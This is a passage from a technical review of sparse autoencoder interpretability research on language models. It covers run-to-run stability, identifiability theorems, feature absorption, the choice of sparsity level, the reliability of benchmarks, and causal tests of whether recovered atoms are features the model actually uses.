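| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The conflict may come from latents that almost never fire. The ReLU SAEs of Song and colleagues had many of these, which lowered the average. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term to revive such latents. The most stable SAE in the table also reconstructed the activations least accurately.

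Song and colleagues also compared the two architectures on artificial data with 16 atoms in eight dimensions. TopK matched the true atoms with an average cosine of 0.97 and the ReLU SAE with 0.63. Random atoms would score roughly 0.6 in so few dimensions, so the ReLU SAE had learned almost nothing. The atoms' strengths in these data could be negative, which a ReLU latent cannot represent. The TopK encoder in their proof keeps negative values. If the one in their experiment did too, its advantage may have come from representing negative strengths and not from its stricter sparsity.

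### Atoms that differ within a shared subspace

When an atom fails to reappear, the second run may have missed the feature, or it may have represented the same part of the activations with different atoms. Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence for the second explanation. They built artificial activations from 100 atoms in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 atoms in nearly every run. A learned atom for the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the plane itself was much more consistent across runs. The spark condition would lead us to expect this, because any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent.

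In GPT-2, the unstable atoms also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, in a subspace that was similar from run to run. But they spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, which is far less restrictive than a plane in 32 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable atom arises in this way.

Unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency. An analyst who studies only the most influential latents may therefore see more agreement between training runs than the overall figures suggest.

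### The same atoms can give different codes

Even if two runs learn the same atoms, they may not use them for the same inputs. This matters because analysts use the codes to decide which features are active in a given text. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello therefore require both to agree. Let z(h) and z′(h) be the codes that two independently trained SAEs give to an activation h, and let D and D′ be their dictionaries. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data,

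‖z(h) − Πz′(h)‖ ≤ ε_z and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

for almost every h. Here Π is a matrix that reorders the latents and may flip their signs. Some tolerances ε_z and ε_D always exist if the codes are bounded, so the definition is useful only when they are small.

The paper's Theorem 3.2 shows that agreement on the dictionary D is not enough, because for some dictionaries any continuous encoder has an alternative that is just as sparse and accurate but activates different atoms on some inputs. For example, if a two-dimensional dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), and unit vectors along (2, 1) and (1, 2), then the activation (1, 1) equals the sum of the first two atoms and also about 0.745 times the sum of the last two. Both codes have two active atoms and no reconstruction error.

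The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that SAEs learn them. The proof uses a dictionary whose atoms all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, which would be very unusual for a language model. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is well known in sparse coding.

### When two runs must agree

The restricted isometry property would rule out this ambiguity, but checking it for every possible set of atoms is impractical. Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that occur. Take two random inputs, and let S be the set of atoms that are active in at least one of them. The dictionary satisfies their approximate restricted isometry property at level δ if, for almost every such S, ‖Dc‖² lies between (1 − δ)‖c‖² and (1 + δ)‖c‖² for every code c that uses only atoms in S. They measure departures from this condition with

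R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)²

where D_S contains only the atoms in S and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S. When the atoms have length one, this equals the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the others in S, averaged over the atoms. Unlike the worst-case constant δ, it is cheap to estimate during training, so it can serve as a penalty.

Nelson and colleagues also make two assumptions about the codes. The first, sufficient richness, requires each atom to have two supports that share only that atom. For any two atoms, there must also be two supports with no atoms in common, one containing each atom. The codes for "dog" and "spaniel" fail this test if every code with "spaniel" also contains "dog", because any two supports that share "spaniel" then share "dog" as well. The second assumption, sufficient diversity, requires the strengths of the active atoms to vary enough to fill a region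 of k-dimensional space. They originally used a weaker version, but when they checked their work with Lean, a computer system for verifying proofs, they found that this version left a gap in the proof.

If two SAEs meet these conditions and reconstruct almost every activation to within ε, their atoms and codes agree up to order and sign, with errors that shrink to zero as ε does (Theorem 3.6). The proof isolates atoms by intersecting subspaces, as in the earlier dictionary theorems, but allows for small errors. The result also assumes that activations are bounded and that each code uses the best possible strengths for the atoms it selects, which a one-pass encoder does not guarantee.

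The error must be very small for the theorem to apply:

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

Here ζ measures how varied the codes are. With 40 active atoms and δ = 0.75, a typical value for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the limit is about 0.001ζ. Even if ζ were 1, far more than the proof provides, the SAE's reconstruction error could be only 0.001 for an activation of length one. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had an error of about 0.4. The theorem shows which properties help two runs to agree, but it doesn't guarantee agreement for these SAEs.

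### From synthetic data to Pythia

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. AbsTopK keeps the k largest values regardless of sign, so one latent can represent two opposite directions. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty based on R(S), and iSAE-ME replaces the one-pass encoder with one that revises its code five times.

After matching the atoms, they measured code overlap as the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either run. They also used orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that selects atoms one by one, to calculate new codes from each learned dictionary. The synthetic data in the table use 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions. The Pythia SAEs have the same dimensions and 40 active latents.

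| SAE | Synthetic: code overlap | Synthetic: average cosine of atoms | Pythia: squared error | Pythia: code overlap | Pythia: overlap with matching pursuit | Pythia: average cosine of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.606 | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.935 | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.933 | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |

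In the synthetic data, half of the feature strengths are negative, so a TopK SAE needs two latents for each feature. It has room for only half of the latents it needs, and different runs can learn different ones. AbsTopK removes this problem and learns almost the same atoms each time, but its codes still overlap by only 0.487. Matching pursuit raises the overlap to 0.914 with the same atoms, so the one-pass encoder is the main obstacle to consistent codes. Replacing it with the five-step encoder raises the overlap to 0.997.

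On Pythia, the same five-step encoder, iSAE-ME, gave the most accurate reconstructions but the lowest agreement between runs. Two of its runs share about 22 of the 40 active latents for a typical token, a code overlap of 0.375, which is slightly below the 0.398 of plain TopK. AbsTopK had the highest overlap at 0.631, or about 31 of 40 latents. The penalty in iSAE made the atoms less alike and improved the overlap with matching pursuit, but it lowered the overlap of the SAE's own codes. On activations from the image model DINOv2, iSAE had the highest code overlap, at 0.585, and iSAE-ME again had the lowest.

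Nelson and colleagues infer that the main remaining obstacle for iSAE-ME is optimisation, because its encoder is evidently powerful enough to reconstruct the activations well. This is plausible, since a more complicated encoder may give gradient descent more places to stop. But they also mention that the SAEs may be too small. Or many different dictionaries may describe Pythia's activations about equally well, in which case better optimisation would not make the runs agree. The synthetic data had an exact solution because they were built from exactly 4,096 atoms, but nobody knows whether one exists for Pythia.

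### Whether more data helps

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the 500-million-token run rose from 2.2% to 16.9% to 28.9%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28.4% to 41.1% to 47.3%. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token run, so a good reconstruction score is little evidence that more data would leave the features unchanged.

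These figures may overstate how well independent runs would agree. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched latents, two of which have the same index in both SAEs. This would be extremely unlikely with independent random starts, so the runs probably began from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose raised a similar concern about earlier work that matched SAEs from different layers of Gemma 2, because Google DeepMind had started all of those SAEs from the same random seed.

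Gerasimov and colleagues varied the starting weights and trained on up to ten billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable ones kept rising slowly. More data therefore reduces the disagreement between runs, but does not seem to remove it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that runs with different amounts of data eventually learn the same features, but their proof assumes that every SAE with the lowest possible loss has the same features and that training approaches that loss, both of which are in doubt.

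### What agreement can establish

If a network has one true dictionary, two runs that disagree cannot both have found it exactly, but both may have come close. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. Each true feature had a close match in the learned dictionary, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but the average between runs was 0.77 because the runs used their extra latents differently. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds and describe SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition.

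Agreement between SAE training runs shows that something common to them shaped the results. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable latents, meaning those that recur across runs, almost disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. The stable latents in the trained model therefore reflect structure that GPT-2 acquired in training, but all the runs could still misrepresent this structure in the same way.

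Song and colleagues propose using agreement between runs as a proxy for recovery of the true features. Agreement was a lower bound on recovery in their synthetic tests, but it is not one in general. In the earlier example of "dog" and "spaniel", an ℓ₁ penalty favours a false atom that combines the two features. If every run reaches the lowest loss, they all learn that atom, and the average cosine between runs is 1. The average cosine with the true atoms is only 0.85, and more runs would not reveal the error.

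## Whether language-model activations meet the theorems' assumptions

The dictionary theorems assume that every activation is a sum of a few atoms, which occur in varied combinations. An analyst applying them also needs roughly the right number of active atoms and enough atoms in total. Nothing guarantees that a language model's activations meet these conditions, but researchers have tested most of them separately.

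### Features that need more than one direction

An atom is a single direction, so the theorems allow a feature to vary only in strength. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue that some features need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates can split it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Position on a circle is an example, because its two coordinates constrain each other.

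Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE atoms with similar directions and rebuilding GPT-2's activations from one group at a time. Three groups each produced a circle, one showing the days of the week, one the months, and one the years of the twentieth century, all in calendar order. Among 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, on a combined score for irreducibility. The researchers do not know why they found so few interpretable examples.

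Atoms can be unidentifiable when activations lie on a circle. Suppose the activations fill a circle of radius one evenly, and an SAE codes each point with one of N evenly spaced atoms. The largest error is sin(π/N), which is 0.43 for seven atoms and 0.22 for 14. Rotating all the atoms together doesn't change this error, and adding atoms always reduces it, so the data determine neither the atoms' directions nor their number. But if the activations occupy only seven points on the circle, seven atoms fit them exactly, and those atoms are unique by the theorem for codes with one active atom.

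So it matters whether a language model represents the week as a continuous ring or as seven separate days. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of continuity in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

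They also moved the representation of a day halfway towards that of the next day and asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the representation equally far in a direction off the ring, one that separated early from late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

Prompts that left the day uncertain did not fill the gaps either. When a prompt went from making one day certain to making two equally likely, the activation stayed near one of the days but moved 21–27% closer to the centre. An ordinary atom behaves this way when its strength falls. Most of the scatter that seemed to fill the gaps in ordinary web text came from the surrounding words, which shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this common shift, the scatter within each day fell from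 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.

The weekday circle is therefore less of a problem for sparse dictionaries than it first appeared. But weekdays are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. They also cite reports of curved structures for numbers, places and times, which may not break up into separate points.

For features that really are continuous, Engels and colleagues propose a revised superposition hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of a few low-dimensional features whose subspaces are nearly perpendicular. An analyst might then identify each subspace as a block, without treating the atoms inside it as separate features. Nelson and colleagues offer a different defence, viewing an SAE as covering a curved surface with flat patches. Their theorem on agreement between runs can apply to the patches if the fit is close enough and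 the data cover the surface densely. Even then, the boundaries between patches need not match the boundaries between concepts.

### Concepts nested inside other concepts

The theorems also require atoms to occur in varied combinations, which is impossible when one concept implies another. For example, every token for the word "short" starts with S. If the atoms for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit vectors a and b, then the token "short" has the activation a + b, and the activations of other S-words contain a without b.

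As with "dog" and "spaniel", we can replace b with b + ta for any number t and still fit every activation. Sparsity favours t = 1, because the merged atom b + a can then represent "short" by itself.

An ℓ₁ penalty also favours every step towards the merger. The code for "short" uses a with strength 1 − t and, if we rescale b + ta to length one, the new atom with strength √(1 + t²). The total is

1 − t + √(1 + t²), for t between 0 and 1

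This falls steadily as t rises. Even a slight move towards merging lowers the loss, so gradient descent that started at the true dictionary would move away from it.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and demonstrated it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made feature 1, active in 5% of inputs, occur only with feature 0, active in 25%. The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the atom for feature 1 became a mixture of both features. For these two features, absorption reduces the average number of active latents per input from 0.30 to 0.25.

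A one-pass encoder can easily give the latent for "starts with S" a reading of 1 for most S-words and 0 for "short" by using encoder weights a − b.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on the Gemma 2 models. One latent appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Another latent, specific to that word, fired instead. Its atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a supervised classifier used for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's cosine, but this second latent fired about five times as strongly. Deleting it greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter, but had no significant effect if the "starts with S" component was first removed from its atom.

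"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not solve the problem. The tests used first-letter spelling, which is an extreme case because every word implies its first letter, so they do not establish how often absorption affects other kinds of concept.

In a broader test, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*) gave a language model texts that activated a latent, asked it to write similar ones, and measured how often the latent fired on the new texts. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, most of the latents they tested scored well. Of 1,347 latents with clear descriptions, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. Human raters, blind to the texts' origin, judged 79% of the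 generated texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of real examples.

These results give some support to the defence that failures are local, since only about 6% of the clearly described latents missed half or more of the new texts. But the test excluded rare latents and those needing a long context, leaving 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled. Latents could also miss such texts for reasons other than absorption.

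Matryoshka SAEs are the main architectural response. The small dictionary inside such an SAE must reconstruct the activation on its own. Suppose it contains only the atom a. If that latent doesn't fire on "short", the dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the latent fires correctly, the error falls to 1. This reduction in error can outweigh the benefit of merging.

The small dictionary has the opposite weakness, because it can reduce its error further by tilting the general atom towards the specific concepts that most often occur with it, as in the earlier case of one latent for both "dog" and "spaniel". Matryoshka SAEs have conflicting scores on SynthSAEBench, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

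### Setting the number of active atoms

The analyst must set how many latents may be active, either directly or through a penalty. Many researchers treat this choice as a trade-off, since fewer active latents are easier to interpret but more reconstruct the activation better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a correct number and that choosing a lower one corrupts the atoms.

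The argument works even for two perpendicular atoms a and b of strength one, if the SAE may use only one atom per input. An input that contains both leaves a squared error of 1. Tilting the SAE's atom for b towards a by a small angle of φ radians raises the error on inputs that contain only b from zero to about φ², but lowers the error on inputs that contain both by about 2φ. For a small enough angle, the decrease outweighs the increase, so the true atoms are not even a local minimum of the average error. If b occurs alone twice as often as it occurs with a, and the SAE's atom for a stays fixed, the average error is lowest at a tilt of 22.5 degrees.

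Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a result of this kind and confirm it in simulations. In one simulation, five perpendicular features were active two at a time on average. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents. Four of the atoms moved towards the fifth feature if it tended to occur with their own features, and away from it if it tended to occur without them. Most topics in language rarely occur together, so an atom for French poetry could therefore acquire a meaningless negative component along the Harry Potter feature.

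A larger simulation had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to five active latents reached a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary under the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually choose the SAE with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity, so they would reject the correct dictionary. All the atoms were affected, so the failures can't be defended as local when the limit is too low.

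Setting the limit on active latents too high did less harm than setting it too low, since the SAE still learned many correct atoms. SAEs that started with too many active latents and moved down to 11 recovered the features, but those that started with too few did not fully recover after the limit rose. Starting high is therefore safer when the right number is uncertain.

Since mixed atoms tend to resemble one another, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the limit that gives the lowest average absolute cosine between atoms. In the simulation, this method gave the correct value of 11. For Gemma-2-2B, it agreed with the setting at which a few latents best predicted known properties of text. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

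The agreement in Gemma is useful evidence, but it does not show that one correct number exists. The true atoms in the main simulations are perpendicular, which favors a measure that gives better scores to perpendicular atoms. A language model may represent related concepts with overlapping directions, in which case the least similar atoms could be the wrong ones.

### Whether there is a correct dictionary size

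Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem allows some surplus atoms but still assumes that a true list of atoms exists. Larger SAEs often use several latents for a feature that a smaller SAE represents with one, an effect called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase L and another for words starting with a capital L. They do not consider this a failure, because whether two latents or one would be more useful depends on the question.

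Leask and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether SAEs converge on a fixed list. In stitching experiments, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some only replaced latents that the smaller SAE already had, but others improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE's set of latents had been incomplete. They also trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the atoms of another SAE. It often broke an atom into meaningful parts. For example, it broke an atom for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

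If this relation were exact and a dictionary contained all four atoms, its spark would be at most 4. A text about Einstein could then be coded with either one active atom or three. Sparsity favours the single atom, just as it favours the merged atom for "short", but this doesn't show that the language model represents Einstein as a basic unit.

Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven kinds of SAE, so a larger dictionary is not necessarily more accurate either. Their filter removed 51% of the latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million, which complicates the comparison. If the excluded latents are less sensitive than the rest, the true decline is steeper.

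The theorems can still be useful without a single correct size, since an analyst may only need atoms that are right at one level of detail. But the data alone do not determine which level to use, as in the earlier electrical circuit example.

### How much trained atoms overlap

Sparse codes are easier to recover when the atoms are nearly perpendicular. Nelson and colleagues measured how close trained SAEs come to this with R(S), the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the other atoms in a set S, averaged over all atoms in S. For each input, they took S to be the 80 atoms with the strongest readings. For random atoms in 768 dimensions, the expected R(S) is 79/768, or about 0.10.

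A TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M scored 0.183. This corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.048 between atoms in the same set, compared with 0.036 for random atoms. The penalty in iSAE reduced the score to 0.114, close to the value for random atoms. On the image model DINOv2, TopK scored 0.163 and iSAE scored 0.130. By this average measure, atoms in trained dictionaries overlap fairly little.

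However, the average can be low even when a few pairs overlap badly. Two identical atoms in a set of 80 would add only 0.025 to R(S), but it would be impossible to tell which of the two was active. Mutual coherence, which depends on the pair that overlaps most, would rise to 1.

Nelson and colleagues also cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms. These pairs also raise mutual coherence almost to 1, so the coherence bound guarantees nothing beyond a single active atom. The problem is less serious for a ReLU SAE than the bound suggests. The classical theorems allow negative strengths, which would let either atom in a pair replace the other, but a ReLU SAE allows only nonnegative strengths, so each atom represents its own direction.

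### Sparse structure in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the latents scored about as well as they did for trained transformers. Finding interpretable latents in a language model therefore does not by itself show that the model learned sparse features during training.

One likely reason is that text is sparse before a network processes it. Each position contains one token out of tens of thousands, and a random network gives different tokens different directions. An SAE can then learn atoms for particular tokens, and many of these atoms will be easy to describe. Like the random matrix applied to the observations earlier, random weights can change the atoms while leaving the codes sparse.

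Agreement between runs distinguishes trained from untrained networks better, since few stable latents remained when Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights. Korznikov and colleagues studied a separate question with their frozen-weight SAEs, because they randomised the SAE and left the language model intact.

Sparsity from either the text or training can satisfy the identifiability theorems' sparsity assumption, but an analyst who wants to attribute the features to the model's own learning needs to know which source it came from.

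### How far to trust the benchmarks

Much of this evidence depends on proxy scores, because the true features are unknown. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six benchmarks from SAEBench, the standard collection. He reran each one on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and, where possible, compared them with how well SAEs recovered known features in artificial data.

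Two benchmarks, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), did badly. SCR trains a deliberately biased classifier, for example one whose only training examples of doctors are male, and tests whether deleting a few latents removes the bias. TPP tests whether deleting latents harms a classifier for one category without harming those for others. With 500 latents deleted, scores on both benchmarks fell as the SAEs trained. Even with ten deleted, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the known features, below 11 of 35 trained ones.

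The table gives the average score of one Gemma Scope SAE on several benchmarks and the smallest difference between two single runs that Chanin considers reliable. Sparse probing predicts properties of a text from a few latents, and sae-probes is a version of this benchmark that uses 113 data sets instead of five.

| Benchmark | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
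| Automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Sparse probing was the most trustworthy of the benchmarks that Chanin could compare with known features, although it did not distinguish well among good SAEs. With 16 latents, almost all trained SAEs predicted single features with more than 99% accuracy, while the average cosine between their atoms and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. These results moderately support the finding about sparsity levels in Gemma, which relies on sparse probing. Chanin could not check automatic descriptions or causal editing against known features, because both need real text or a real language model.

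Small improvements in architecture are much harder to verify. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and the versions differed by more than chance on only seven of 34 scores. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which can be better for a wrong dictionary than for the correct one. On several other benchmarks, a different version scored best with each seed.

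The same problem affects a result from Nelson and colleagues. In their tests, iSAE scored higher than AbsTopK by 0.001 on sparse probing, 0.018 on SCR and 0.012 on TPP. Based on these scores, they suggest that less overlap between atoms may improve performance on practical tasks. If the thresholds in the table are even roughly right for Pythia, all three differences could be noise.

Chanin's audit did not cover SAEBench's absorption score, which is meant to diagnose one fault. The evidence that absorption exists is stronger than any benchmark score, because it includes a derivation from the loss, a simulation with known features, and the deletion experiment on "short". Estimates of how common absorption is, and claims that a new architecture reduces it, still depend on SAEBench's score.

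## When a recovered atom may be called the model's own feature

To conclude that a model has a feature for legal contracts because an SAE atom responds to them, an analyst needs four premises:

1. Sparse code: each activation h is, to a good approximation, a sum Dz in which only a few atoms are active.
2. Uniqueness: no other dictionary with equally sparse codes fits the activations as well, apart from changes of order and scale.
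3. Training: the SAE found D, and its encoder computes z.
4. Use: the rest of the network computes with the separate entries of z.

Identifiability theorems concern only uniqueness. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, for example, assumes that sparse codes exist and does not establish whether training will find the dictionary.

The dictionary theorems cannot show that the network uses a recovered feature either, because they depend only on the distribution of h. Suppose we keep a network's layers up to the one we are studying and replace all the later ones. The activations at that layer stay the same, and so does any SAE trained on them, but the new layers may compute with different quantities. So no method that relies only on these activations, including a comparison of repeated SAE runs, can show which quantities the network uses. The theorems on linear recovery do take the network's predictions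 into account, but they determine the last hidden layer only up to a linear map, which can mix the features.

### Three meanings of "true feature"

These premises are easy to confuse because researchers use "true feature" in three ways. In research on recovering latent factors from data, it usually means a factor in the world, such as whether a document is a contract. In tests on artificial data, it means an entry of the code z that the experimenter used to build the activations. In work on a network's internal computations, it means a variable that the network uses to produce its output.

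A language model might recognise contracts by their numbered clauses and the word "hereinafter". The factor in the world is then the type of document, but the variable in the network is closer to a style of writing. An SAE can also find atoms for tokens in an untrained transformer. These atoms correspond to something real in the text, but the network has not learned to use them.

A sparse code generates the activations only in artificial data. A language model computes its activations from tokens, layer by layer, and h = Dz describes the result. Whether earlier layers write the atoms separately and whether later layers read them are both causal questions.

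### A unique code that the next layer does not read

A network with two dimensions is enough to show that atoms can be unique without the network using them. Let the atom (1, 0) stand for French and (0, 1) for German, and let every text be in one of these languages, with a strength between 0 and 2. The activations then lie on two lines through the origin, so the atoms are unique up to order and scale, as in the earlier example with three colours, and an SAE can recover them perfectly.

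Now suppose that the next layer has a single neuron,

y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

and that the rest of the network receives only y. A French text of strength 2 has the activation (2, 0) and gives y = 1. A German text of strength 2 has the activation (0, 2) and also gives y = 1. The network computes with the sum h₁ + h₂, which we might call "foreign language". This sum corresponds to the direction (1, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.71 with either atom.

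Deleting the French atom from a French text lowers y from 1 to 0, so the atom affects the output. But replacing it with the German atom at the same strength leaves y at 1, which shows that the network does not use French as a separate variable. The deletion test alone therefore doesn't prove that the network uses a feature for French.

A network may keep French and German apart even if it never uses the difference, because the two languages already differ in their tokens and training doesn't necessarily remove unused information. In a real transformer, many later layers can use the same activation, so an analyst would have to repeat the swap and measure outputs that might depend on the language.

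### The case for interventions

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), by Joshi, Reizinger and colleagues, sets out the general argument for such experiments. It uses Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels. Applied to a model's refusal of harmful requests, the questions are:

- Association: do certain activations predict whether the model refuses?
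- Intervention: does changing these activations change how often it refuses?
- Counterfactual: for one particular prompt with which the model complied, what change would have made it refuse?

Evidence at one level does not justify a conclusion at a higher level. For example, an activation may predict refusal only because an earlier layer represents another concept that affects both the activation and the refusal. Training an SAE shows only that its atoms reconstruct the training data sparsely. An accurate description of a latent shows when it fires, but not what it does.

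Joshi, Reizinger and colleagues cite cases in which this difference mattered. In one, a classifier accurately detected a concept from the activations, but pushing the activations along the direction it used did not reliably change the model's behaviour. In another, deleting a set of components suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but did so less reliably on other kinds of prompt.

They also argue that what we can identify depends on which experiments we can run. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, but we can tell them apart by bringing a magnet near them. In the language example, deletion could not distinguish a network that reads "French" from one that reads "foreign language", but a swap could.

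In their view, determining exactly what a feature means requires counterfactual evidence, which is mostly unavailable without controlled supervision. Such evidence is partly easier to get for neural networks than for, say, patients in a medical trial, because one can run the same prompt twice and change an activation the second time. It is harder to know which change to the activation would correspond to "the same text, but not a contract".

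### Atoms that match a feature but never fire

Interventions are easiest to interpret in a network whose features are known. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network like those of Elhage and colleagues to compress 32 features into eight dimensions and then reconstruct them. The loss weighted some features more than others, and the network kept the 22 most important and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained two TopK SAEs with 128 atoms each on the eight-dimensional activations, one that worked well with four active latents and a deliberately poor one with 13.

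For each of the 22 features, Bal found the atom with the largest absolute cosine. He then presented the feature alone, deleted the atom from the code, and compared the fall in that feature's output with the average change in the other outputs. The ratio of the two is the specificity of the deletion. He also ran the reverse test, adding the atom when the feature was absent.

In the good SAE, all 22 features had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.90, and the median specificity was 169. This is a useful positive control because the small network's output layer reads each feature along its own direction. The use premise is therefore true by design, and the deletions confirmed it for most features.

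In the poor SAE, the median specificity was zero. For 17 of the 22 features, the matched atom never fired in 500 samples that contained the feature, so deleting it changed nothing. Bal calls such atoms causally inert. They make up 77% of all the matched pairs, although his abstract describes them as 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 threshold. At the stated recovery rate of 0.11, only two or three features would have passed, and he identifies only one of the 17 inert atoms as passing.

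Bal later repeated the experiment with a fully deterministic training procedure. In the poor SAE, 18 of the 22 features passed the threshold, and three of those 18 had inert atoms. The good SAE again recovered all 22, two of which had inert atoms. The poor SAE's figures depend heavily on the training run.

All five inert atoms in the second experiment are inert for the same reason. Features 1 and 8, for example, point in almost exactly opposite directions, and atom 78 lies along the same line. It fires whenever feature 1 is present but never for feature 8, because a TopK latent of this kind cannot be negative. The matching ignores sign, so atom 78 still counts as a match for feature 8, with a cosine of 0.9997. Forcing the atom to a negative value raises the output for feature 8, with a specificity of 310. An analyst could therefore use this atom to steer feature 8 but not to detect it.

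The SAE may still have coded feature 8. Each feature is present in 5% of inputs, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a feature's direction has length one, leaving it out of the code adds about 0.017 to the average squared error. Leaving out two would add 0.033, which is three times the total error of 0.011 that Bal originally reported for SAEs with four active latents. Other atoms therefore probably code both features, and a search that accounted for sign might have found them. These five cases may have more to do with matching by absolute cosine than with the SAEs.

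The other kind of inert atom is more worrying for an analyst. It points in roughly the right direction, but its latent stays inactive because other latents have the k largest activations. The atom with a cosine of 0.92 in the first experiment was apparently of this kind. A cosine measures only whether the dictionary is right, so it cannot reveal this failure of the encoder. A simple check of whether the latent fires when the feature is present can reveal it.

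Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 on 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and astronomy, with eight prompts that expressed each concept and eight that did not. He estimated each concept's direction from the difference between the two averages and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching atom, and one of these atoms was inert. The median specificity was 1.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.3, so it is unclear whether deleting a typical matched atom affected its own concept more than the others. Seven atoms from one layer are too few to estimate how common inert atoms are. Having so few matches could also mean that the prompts gave poor estimates of the concepts' directions.

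### Deleting the features for single words

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested real language models on a much larger scale in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They studied latents associated with a single word because the expected effect of deleting one is clear. The model should give that word a lower score. For the deletion experiments, they selected latents whose atoms closely matched the embedding of one token, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. Wherever such a latent fired in 4,096 passages of text, they subtracted its atom, multiplied by the latent's strength, from the activation. They compared the effect with that of deleting other latents of similar strength from the same SAE.

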